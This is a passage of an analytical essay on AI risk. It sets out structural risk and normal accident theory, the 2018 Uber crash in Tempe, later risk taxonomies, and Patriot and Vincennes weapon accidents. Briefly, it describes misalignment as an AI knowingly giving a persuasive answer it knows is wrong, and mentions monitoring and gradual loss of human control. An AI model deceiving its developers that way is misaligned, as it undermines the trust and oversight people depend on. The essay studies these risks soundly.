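Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, approach the subject through economics and regulation. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity or the internet, a powerful technology that spreads slowly and that people can and should control. This sense of the word is unrelated to Perrow's, which describes accidents.

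Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly concerns Maas's premise about competition. They write that companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking have often raced to cut costs on safety because they could make others pay for the harm, and that these races ended when regulation made the companies pay. Waymo had a reputation as the most cautious developer of self-driving cars and was ahead of its rivals. Cruise had taken more risks, lost its license and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. They also see little reason for countries to race, because the harm from an accident mostly falls on the country that allowed it. They point out that nuclear power did not lead to an arms race as nuclear weapons did.

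This argument is a useful correction to the assumption that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but it works best for accidents with an obvious culprit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to show that a product caused a given harm, and where companies have arguably neglected safety and regulators have been slow. Normal accidents are also hard to attribute, almost by definition, because no single failure explains them. If an agent from one company, a tool from a second and the settings of a third combine to cause a loss, a regulator will struggle to decide who should pay.

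Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on slow adoption. Safety concerns had kept complex models out of many important decisions, and they saw no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, though they named the adoption rate as the thing to watch. By March 2026, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* described growing industrial use of agents in software engineering, business automation and robotics, so regulators may have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and its own dynamics. Maas's argument is strongest for military AI, since armed forces cannot count on slow decisions or a shared interest in safety.

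## Classifying AI risk as accident, misuse or structure

Maas counted competition among several reasons to expect accidents. A year later, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, both affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued that competitive incentives need separate attention because the usual ways of classifying AI risk leave them out. Their short article for the website Lawfare, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), introduced the idea of structural risk.

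### What the accident and misuse views leave out

At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically or maliciously, for example to fake a video of a politician or to guide a drone carrying a bomb. Accident risk is harm from AI behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. An early research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), had defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge from machine learning, for instance when developers specify the wrong objective. This idea is much wider than Perrow's. A single badly chosen objective can cause an accident in this sense, so accident risk includes component failure accidents, normal accidents and cases in which nothing breaks.

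People who worry about misuse want to change the motives of malicious individuals or keep powerful tools away from them. They propose reviewing AI research before publication, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing offenders. People who worry about accidents want engineers to be more careful and competent. They work on making systems interpretable, so people can see why a system acts as it does, and robust, so it does not fail badly in new circumstances.

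Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both views useful but objected that they focus on the last step before the harm. The chain of causes is often much longer, so policymakers who look only at the end of it miss earlier chances to intervene. Their main example was the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the European railways contributed to the war because armies mobilized on interlocking timetables. Governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, even if they were acting defensively and unsure what the other side would do. Historians still debate how much this mattered, but if the interpretation is right, the railways helped cause a catastrophe even though nobody misused them and the trains ran as intended.

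Structural risk covers influences in two directions. In one direction, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Suppose AI helped a country analyze sensor data well enough to find its rival's missile submarines. The rival could no longer count on retaliating after a nuclear attack, so it would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. War might follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave less dramatic examples, such as AI creating monopolies by favoring large companies, or eroding privacy by making personal data more profitable.

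The existing situation also shapes how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed." An official can fully understand the risk of accidents and still feel unable to avoid it.

Governments can change such incentives at home through regulation and liability. No authority can do the same between countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for more work on shared norms and institutions, with social scientists and historians joining the engineers and ethicists. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that countries can sometimes establish these, at least for a while.

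### Changing one agent's behavior

To tell these views apart, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested imagining that one agent had behaved differently. If the risk would fall a great deal because a terrorist lost interest or an engineer took more care, the misuse or accident view is adequate. They argued that in many situations the risk would hardly change, and compared these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than what set off the snow.

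The effect of one agent's caution depends on how many agents there are. Suppose that *N* companies each have an independent probability *q* of causing a disaster. As with repeated trials of one system, the probability P of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If *q* is 10% and there is only one company, making it perfectly safe removes the whole risk. If there are ten such companies, P is 65%, and making one of them perfectly safe reduces it only to 61%. If all ten instead halve their own risk, P falls to 40%, a much larger reduction. One company's caution would help even less if its customers moved to a less careful rival.

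The calculation treats *q* as fixed, but the structural argument is that competition raises it. Competition doesn't always do so, since buyers may pay extra for a safer car. It mainly threatens safety that doesn't help a company win, above all the safety of people who are neither its customers nor its employees, such as pedestrians.

### The debt to Perrow

In their article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention neither Perrow nor Sagan and do not use the terms "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling." Structural risk is therefore not an explicit extension of normal accident theory, though the ideas overlap in several places.

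Perrow looked beyond the operator to explain Three Mile Island, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe look beyond the last causal step. The railway timetables of 1914 also fit the definition of tight coupling closely, because each train depended on the others, the steps had to follow one order, and governments had little slack to reconsider. Perrow and Sagan also wrote about incentives, such as production pressure and military units' concern for their budgets.

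Structure means different things in normal accident theory and in structural risk. For Perrow it was the connections among the parts of one system, several of which fail in a normal accident. In 1914 the danger came from rival governments responding to each other, each for reasons that made sense to it, and nothing had to fail. A nuclear plant with no competitors can still have a normal accident, and two countries can have a ruinous arms race even if all their weapons are simple and reliable.

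The remedies differ for the same reason. The owner of a chemical plant can make it safer by adding storage tanks or slowing down a process, whatever other companies do, but a country that slows down its own weapons may just put itself at a disadvantage. However, competition can also produce the kind of system in which Perrow expected normal accidents. Rivalry had made American nuclear forces tightly coupled, and Work described a similar pressure toward speed.

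### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied their argument to one AI accident in detail. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

On their account, commentators first blamed the car's unreliable vision, but it later emerged that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Better engineering might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that preventing similar accidents would also require changing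 these incentives.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its investigation nine months after their article appeared. The data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) show that the car's vision was a larger part of the problem than they had suggested:

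| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Either not moving or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so it planned to steer around her |
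| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, so it recognized an emergency but waited |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected something in good time, but the software never classified it as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of the object's movement and had to start predicting its path again. The designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

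The earlier account also mentions only one "emergency brake", although the car had two. One was part of Uber's software. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. After that, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car maneuver violently.

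When the software recognized the emergency, the car was going 43 mph, or 19.3 meters per second, and was about 23 meters from the point of impact. Stopping from a speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of v²/2a, which is about 27 meters at the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared. The car would therefore have hit Herzberg even without the delay, although more slowly. But the police found that the car could brake at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters, so immediate full braking could in principle just have prevented the collision. Both the late recognition and the restrictions on braking contributed to Herzberg's death.

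The other emergency brake was Volvo's own. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving. The two companies gave a technical reason for this rather than a competitive one. They said that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. By December 2018, however, Uber was running both systems together.

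The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and she looked down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. But the agency also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

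*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) provides better evidence about competitive pressure. Macrae, who studies organizational risk at the University of Nottingham, analyzed 48 documents on the crash, including 18 from the NTSB and 23 press reports. According to the press reports, Uber set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed the software's emergency braking a few days later. Managers were preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive, whose predecessor had said that Uber would be finished if it was not among the first companies with driverless cars. This supports the motives that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, but it is not fully independent confirmation, since much of the reporting dates from 2018 and was already available to them.

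Macrae divides the causes of the crash into structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones, but uses "structural" in Perrow's sense, citing both Perrow and Sagan on complexity and coupling. One structural cause is the rapid release of new software onto public roads with few checks, so that a programmer's mistake could quickly affect how a car drove. Macrae classifies competitive pressure as cultural. Macrae, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, therefore finds structural causes in the crash, but uses the term differently.

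The crash was probably not a normal accident. Several features of the software combined with an inattentive operator in a way that nobody seems to have planned for, and no sensor or system reported a fault. But people at Uber knew about the separate hazards. Operators often encountered jaywalkers and had trained with dummies that imitated them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Macrae recounts that a few days before the crash, a manager had urged the company not to drive the cars more than necessary. Perrow did not count Challenger and Bhopal as normal accidents because they involved avoidable mistakes like these, and the same reasoning would exclude the Tempe crash.

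The one-agent test gives different results for this crash and for the risk of such crashes. Many single changes could have saved Herzberg. For example, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down. But replacing that operator would have barely reduced the overall risk, because every car depended on one person staying alert and other operators had used their phones too. Different decisions by Uber's managers would have reduced it much more. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival in the same market, used two operators per car, so competition did not force Uber to use one.

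Regulation illustrates structural risk better than the brakes do. According to Macrae, after California revoked Uber's permission to test self-driving cars there, Uber chose Arizona partly because it regulated them so lightly. California's strictness had moved some of the danger to another state instead of removing it. The NTSB responded by requesting a new requirement for everyone who tests such systems, not only Uber, as quoted in a letter from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2020).

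### Disputes over "structural" and "accident"

The Tempe crash also appears in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), a later attempt to settle what "structural" means. Sam Clarke, also of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone observed that people had begun to use the term for somewhat different ideas. They proposed treating structure mainly as a perspective, not as a category alongside accidents and misuse. From this perspective, we can ask how incentives contribute to any given risk, including one that looks like an accident. It makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, but we can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed.

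They did see two useful groups of cases, which correspond to the two directions in the 2019 article. One group is AI risks with structural causes, including the Tempe crash (although they mistakenly call the victim a passenger). The other is risks that may not seem to involve AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war after AI has exposed hidden missiles. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. Among the purely structural cases, Clarke and Whittlestone included scenarios in which nobody is malicious or incompetent, but companies and armies gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up with their rivals.

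In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote that he believed most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival, is structural, as it is with climate change. Krueger argued that the word "accident" excuses developers, because it suggests an unpredictable event when the danger was obvious and they did not take it seriously enough. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought the more likely culprits were ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

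Several people replied that calling something an accident does not mean no one is to blame. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that Three Mile Island is officially called an accident, yet the President's Commission assigned plenty of blame for it.

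The replies show that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, but they do not justify dividing all AI risk into accident and misuse. Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that does not, and thought this especially important for newcomers, who tend to assume that the danger must come from bad people. But Byrnes agreed that neither word fits some cases, such as a war in which two countries each use AI as intended and civilization is destroyed in the crossfire. Krueger likewise explained that the main objection was to treating the two terms as the only possibilities.

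Krueger's complaint about unpredictability applies better to normal accidents than to accident risk in general, because calling a disaster a normal accident means claiming that people could not have foreseen it. That claim would be hard to defend for the Tempe crash.

A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing a finer scale from law, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. This scale would be better for assigning blame. At Tempe, it would direct attention to how much Uber's managers knew about inattentive operators. But every step describes what one agent intended or knew, so the scale cannot capture a risk that would remain whoever was in charge. One of the two authors later came to find the whole vocabulary mostly confusing, and preferred to say that things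 go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three at once.

### Structural risk as a theory of complex systems

Other researchers kept structural risk as a category and tried to divide it. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) builds on Clarke's two groups and adds a third. "Antecedent structural causes" are conditions such as a race between companies that leads one of them to release an untested model. "Antecedent AI system causes" begin with the technology, as when social media algorithms change how people form political opinions. "Deleterious feedback loops" are cycles in which each side's response makes the situation worse. For example, two countries that distrust each other might automate their weapons, which would give each more reason to distrust the other.

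The feedback loops are a useful addition, because the 2019 article treats the two directions separately and an arms race involves both. The boundaries are less convincing. Kilian gives the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an example of an AI system cause, though this is also a standard case of misuse, and admits that it can be hard to tell which cause came first. The category is also too broad to help in choosing a remedy, since it includes biological weapons, social media, open-source software and the gradual loss of human decision-making.

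Kilian and Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, both describe structural risks in the language of complex systems, in which small disturbances can grow into large failures. Pilditch attributes structural risk to interactions whose results are hard to deduce from the starting conditions. These accounts bring the idea of structural risk closer to Perrow than it was in 2019, but they also make it easier to confuse complexity with incentives. A race between two companies can be dangerous even if everyone understands it perfectly, and better models of complex systems would not give either company a reason to slow down.

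Safety engineers use "structure" in another sense. When Kroll and colleagues write that risk depends on a system's structure, they mean that designers can remove some hazards instead of adding controls to contain them. They distinguish hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, from the losses that may follow. An investigator using this distinction could have listed a single distracted operator as a hazard at Uber before anyone was hurt, without first deciding whether to classify any resulting harm as accident, misuse or structure.

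### What later frameworks kept

The three-part classification spread quickly. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an article on the European Union's AI law, opens with accident, misuse and structural risks as a standard list and credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites both their article and Kilian's.

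The most detailed successor is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. Shah had defended the word "accident" two years earlier, and Dafoe, who had since joined the company, was also an author. The paper keeps misuse and structural risks but replaces accidents with two groups. *Misalignment* means that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving a persuasive answer that it knows is wrong. *Mistakes* are cases in which the system does not know that its actions will cause harm, for example when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs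 maintenance.

Shah and colleagues made this change because they group risks by the measures that would prevent them, and a system that works against its developer calls for different precautions from one that is misinformed. The older category of accidents included both. They add that their groups overlap and do not cover everything, which answers part of Krueger's objection. The *misalignment* category has its own difficulty because it depends on what an AI system "knows," a word they admit to using in a very broad sense.

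*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey from the same year, makes a similar division but keeps the older term "accident". It separates accidents from misuse and misalignment, and defines accidents as unintentional failures by developers who follow reasonable safety practices. One of its examples is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code, which is close to what Perrow called a component failure accident. Another is the Challenger disaster, which doesn't fit the survey's definition well if Perrow was right about the mistakes behind it.

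Shah and colleagues use a version of the one-agent test to define structural risks as harms that arise among several people, organizations or AI systems and that "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls" could not have prevented. Their wording is stricter than that of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who asked in 2019 whether changing one agent would alter the level of risk, rather than whether it would have prevented the harm.

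Under the stricter wording, a normal accident such as Three Mile Island would not count as structural, because repairing the relief valve would have prevented that particular accident. Perrow's point was that some other combination of failures would eventually have caused another one, and we can see this only by asking about the level of risk. Such an accident would not fit easily among mistakes either, which Shah and colleagues define as a short series of outputs from one AI system that directly causes harm.

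Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their detailed plans. They consider structural risks hard for a developer to address because many require new norms or institutions. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged releases, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. This is reasonable for component failures, which testing can find one at a time, but Perrow would have disputed it for systems in which the danger comes from unexpected combinations of failures. Some of the measures they propose against misalignment, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access, might also help contain a normal accident, although Shah and colleagues did not choose these measures for that purpose.

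## Case studies of accidents with older automated weapons

Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent nearly all severe harm from mistakes. Armed forces tested automated air defense systems before using them in war and still had serious accidents, which offers some evidence on this. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, used several of these accidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) to argue that autonomous weapons would have normal accidents too. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reexamined some of the same cases in *Machine Failing* (2024) and mostly blamed how the US military buys software.

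### Damage potential and mass fratricide

Scharre asked how the risk of an autonomous weapon differs from that of a similar weapon with a human in the loop. He assumed that the weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions and looked at what happens when it fails.

A system's *damage potential* is the damage it could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how much time passes between a failure and its correction. A self-driving car is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track, and a steering wheel reduces the danger only if someone attentive has time to use it. For a weapon, damage potential also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

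To illustrate this, Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. Suppose they all use the same targeting software, and it starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Search | Likely damage before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes of flight, with a narrow view | One wrong target |
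| Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact | The weapon | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One wrong target for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A person approves each one | Wide area | One stray missile |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over thousands of miles | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

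Armed forces also buy weapons in large numbers, and identical copies share the same flaws. Scharre therefore wanted commanders to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type in use at the same time. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, but a software error or a successful hack could turn a whole fleet of weapons against its own side, which Scharre called *mass fratricide*.

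Even if each weapon is reliable, a shared flaw can make a catastrophe much more likely without raising the average number of failures. Suppose a force has 100 autonomous weapons, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a battle, so on average one fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more weapons fail in the same battle is less than one in ten million. If all the weapons share one flaw and the same conditions trigger it in every weapon, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together.

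This argument depends on common-mode failure and slow correction, not on interactive complexity. A plain programming error in a simple weapon could cause mass fratricide if nobody could recall the weapons. Scharre uses Perrow's theory to support a separate claim, that testing cannot find every flaw in a complex system. One of his examples combines the two ideas. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

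### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main military evidence is a pair of accidents with the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. He had no case of mass fratricide to cite. The Patriot's radar finds an object and its computer classifies it. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the sky was much more crowded and mistakes were more likely.

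The first accident happened early on March 23, 2003, local time, soon after the invasion of Iraq began (Scharre dates it to March 24). A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which an aircraft answers a coded signal, should have corrected the error but did not. The operator had to approve the launch, and did so. The missile killed both crew members. Scharre counts three independent failures, in classification, IFF and human judgment, and argues that one or two would have been manageable. He attributes the human failure to automation bias, citing an Army investigation that criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question."

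However, the three failures were not independent. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The classification error in turn affected the operators, who were judging a track that the system had already labeled a missile.

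The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit might not display. A second, unencrypted mode could have helped identify the plane, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which may have made the codes harder to get. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering types from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado happened to match the definition as it began its descent.

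The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

This partly resembles a normal accident, because a late shipment on the ground combined with an unrelated, hidden electrical fault in the air. But the weakness of IFF was well known. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it was puzzled why nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

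After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing. On April 2 the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, detected a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and hit it instead. The pilot died. Scharre considers this explanation possible but says Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the plane.

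On this account, the second shootdown fits Perrow's definition better than the first. A phantom missile, a misunderstood order, an automatic firing mode and a passing aircraft combined in a way that nobody seems to have expected. Putting the launchers on standby as a precaution also gave false reassurance, because taking them off standby was in effect an order to fire.

US Central Command released a summary that gives a different account, according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of failures. In this account, a Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, and a coordination center then labeled the plane's path as a missile track. If so, there was no phantom missile, and the second shootdown was a misidentification much like the first. Scharre's strongest military example of a normal accident therefore depends on a disputed reconstruction.

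### How rare failures add up

The Patriots' rate of friendly fire was high per engagement but may have been very low per observation of a friendly aircraft. They fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The batteries could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could cause an accident.

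If each battery had one chance to misidentify each flight, the number of chances, *n*, would be 60 × 41,000, or 2.46 million. If the probability of a shootdown on each chance is *p*, the expected number of shootdowns is *np*:

| Probability per chance, *p* | Expected shootdowns, *np* | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 246 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
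| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% |

Scharre uses the first of these probabilities to show how badly intuition can mislead. Officials might approve a weapon that tests had shown to be 99.99% safe and then lose hundreds of aircraft in a major campaign.

The two actual shootdowns are a rate of about one in 1.2 million chances, but two events are too few for a precise estimate. Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 3 shootdowns per million chances. The assumptions are also crude. The count of 2.46 million chances is too high because no battery could see every flight, though one plane might pass the same battery several times, which would add chances. The chances were also not independent, since a plane with a broken IFF was in danger from every battery on its route.

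The figure of 18% is less damning than it seems, because the Patriots had few Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot at and engaged only nine. Even if they had misidentified only one friendly flight in 20,500, they would have shot down two friendly aircraft, and 18% of their engagements would still have been mistakes. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was well suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

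Scharre writes that this effect of exposure makes unlikely accidents "normal." This differs from Perrow's sense of the word, since exposure raises the expected number of accidents for simple weapons too. The exposure figures help explain why a rare failure happened in Iraq, but they are not evidence that complexity or tight coupling made it more likely.

### People as a fail-safe

The operators failed to prevent either shootdown, but Scharre argues that people kept the damage small because they could see that something had gone wrong and stop firing. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the Tornado error until it ran out of missiles. The danger was realistic because Patriots had often "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Shortly after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar also locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone.

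Scharre concludes that a human in the loop loosens coupling, because each approval separates one attack from the next. His preferred model is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortars. Its computer sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator still confirms each target. Scharre admits that approval isn't always practical. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for it, because a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators.

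In the Patriot's case, much of the correction came from commanders, who ordered the standby after the first shootdown. The second happened ten days later anyway. According to Hawley, the Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. This prevented further shootdowns but left little protection against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. People did limit the damage, but it took them more than a week and left the Army with a much less useful weapon.

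The shootdowns also weaken Scharre's claim that differences among human operators protect against mass failure, because uniform training can create common-mode failures among people too. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the software, so many crews might have made the same decision about the Tornado.

Hawley doubts that operators can reliably supervise such systems. The general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He wanted crews to practice on difficult and ambiguous cases, but the Army had shortened their training after the 1991 Gulf War and mostly drilled them in set procedures.

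Scharre also considered whether armed forces could copy high-reliability organizations. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict program covering design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which the program had not certified. This is good evidence that organizations can make a dangerous technology much safer, but Scharre thought it practically impossible to enforce such standards for autonomous weapons across many military communities and countries.

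### Ding's alternative

Ding argues that both schools focus too much on how armed forces operate a system, when contractors and procurement officials may have made the decisive choices years earlier. He calls his alternative *software development lifecycle theory*. The American military has usually bought software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements and contractors then design, build and test the product in sequence. The soldiers and sailors who will use it have little say until the end, when major changes are expensive.

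According to Ding, this makes accidents more likely because the controls may be confusing, developers may not learn how people will use the system, and it may be too late to correct faults that users find. He gives an example from 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the Patriot's computer less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

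Ding's criticism is partly unfair to Perrow, whose account of Three Mile Island covers design choices such as the misleading valve light and the missing gauge for the water level. What Ding adds is an explanation of how such choices get made, and predictions that differ from those of the older theories:

| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory | Lifecycle theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the accident** | New and unexpected interactions | Mistakes that operators fail to contain | Predictable problems that nobody fixed |
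| **How software contributes** | It adds complexity and tight coupling | Operators lack the training to manage it | Its developers did not get enough feedback from users |
| **When the main decisions happen** | During design and in operation | After the system enters service | When officials and contractors set the requirements, often years earlier |

He tested the theories on four cases by process tracing, which means following the chain of causes in each case and comparing it with each theory's predictions. The best evidence for his theory would be a known flaw that came from development, did not make the system more complex and that training could not have fixed. He also looked for signs that procurement had created the complexity or poor operation that the other theories emphasize. His sources included declassified documents and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems.

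The first kind of evidence is a fair test of lifecycle theory, but the second is too easy to pass. All software has a development process, and an investigator can trace almost any fault back to it, so even a perfect example of a normal accident could count as support for the theory.

### The Vincennes and the McCain

On July 3, 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacker might. They had about four minutes between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

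Ding traces this error to the display. Aegis showed a plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on similar ships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s that the display should show this. His managers refused, partly because screen space was limited and they feared giving operators too much information. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page accident report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never RCA.

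In another reconstruction, the *Vincennes* shootdown looks more like a normal accident. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. The computer may have automatically changed this to a number that a nearby American ship had entered for the same plane. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about 4474, they would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

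Ding replies that the system should have warned operators when it changed a number, and an expert he interviewed said that such risks were well established. That would support his argument, but the need for a particular warning is often obvious only after an accident. If the reconstruction is right, the *Vincennes* accident supports normal accident theory more than Ding allows, because two automatic changes interacted with a reasonable assumption and the crew had almost no time to discover the problem.

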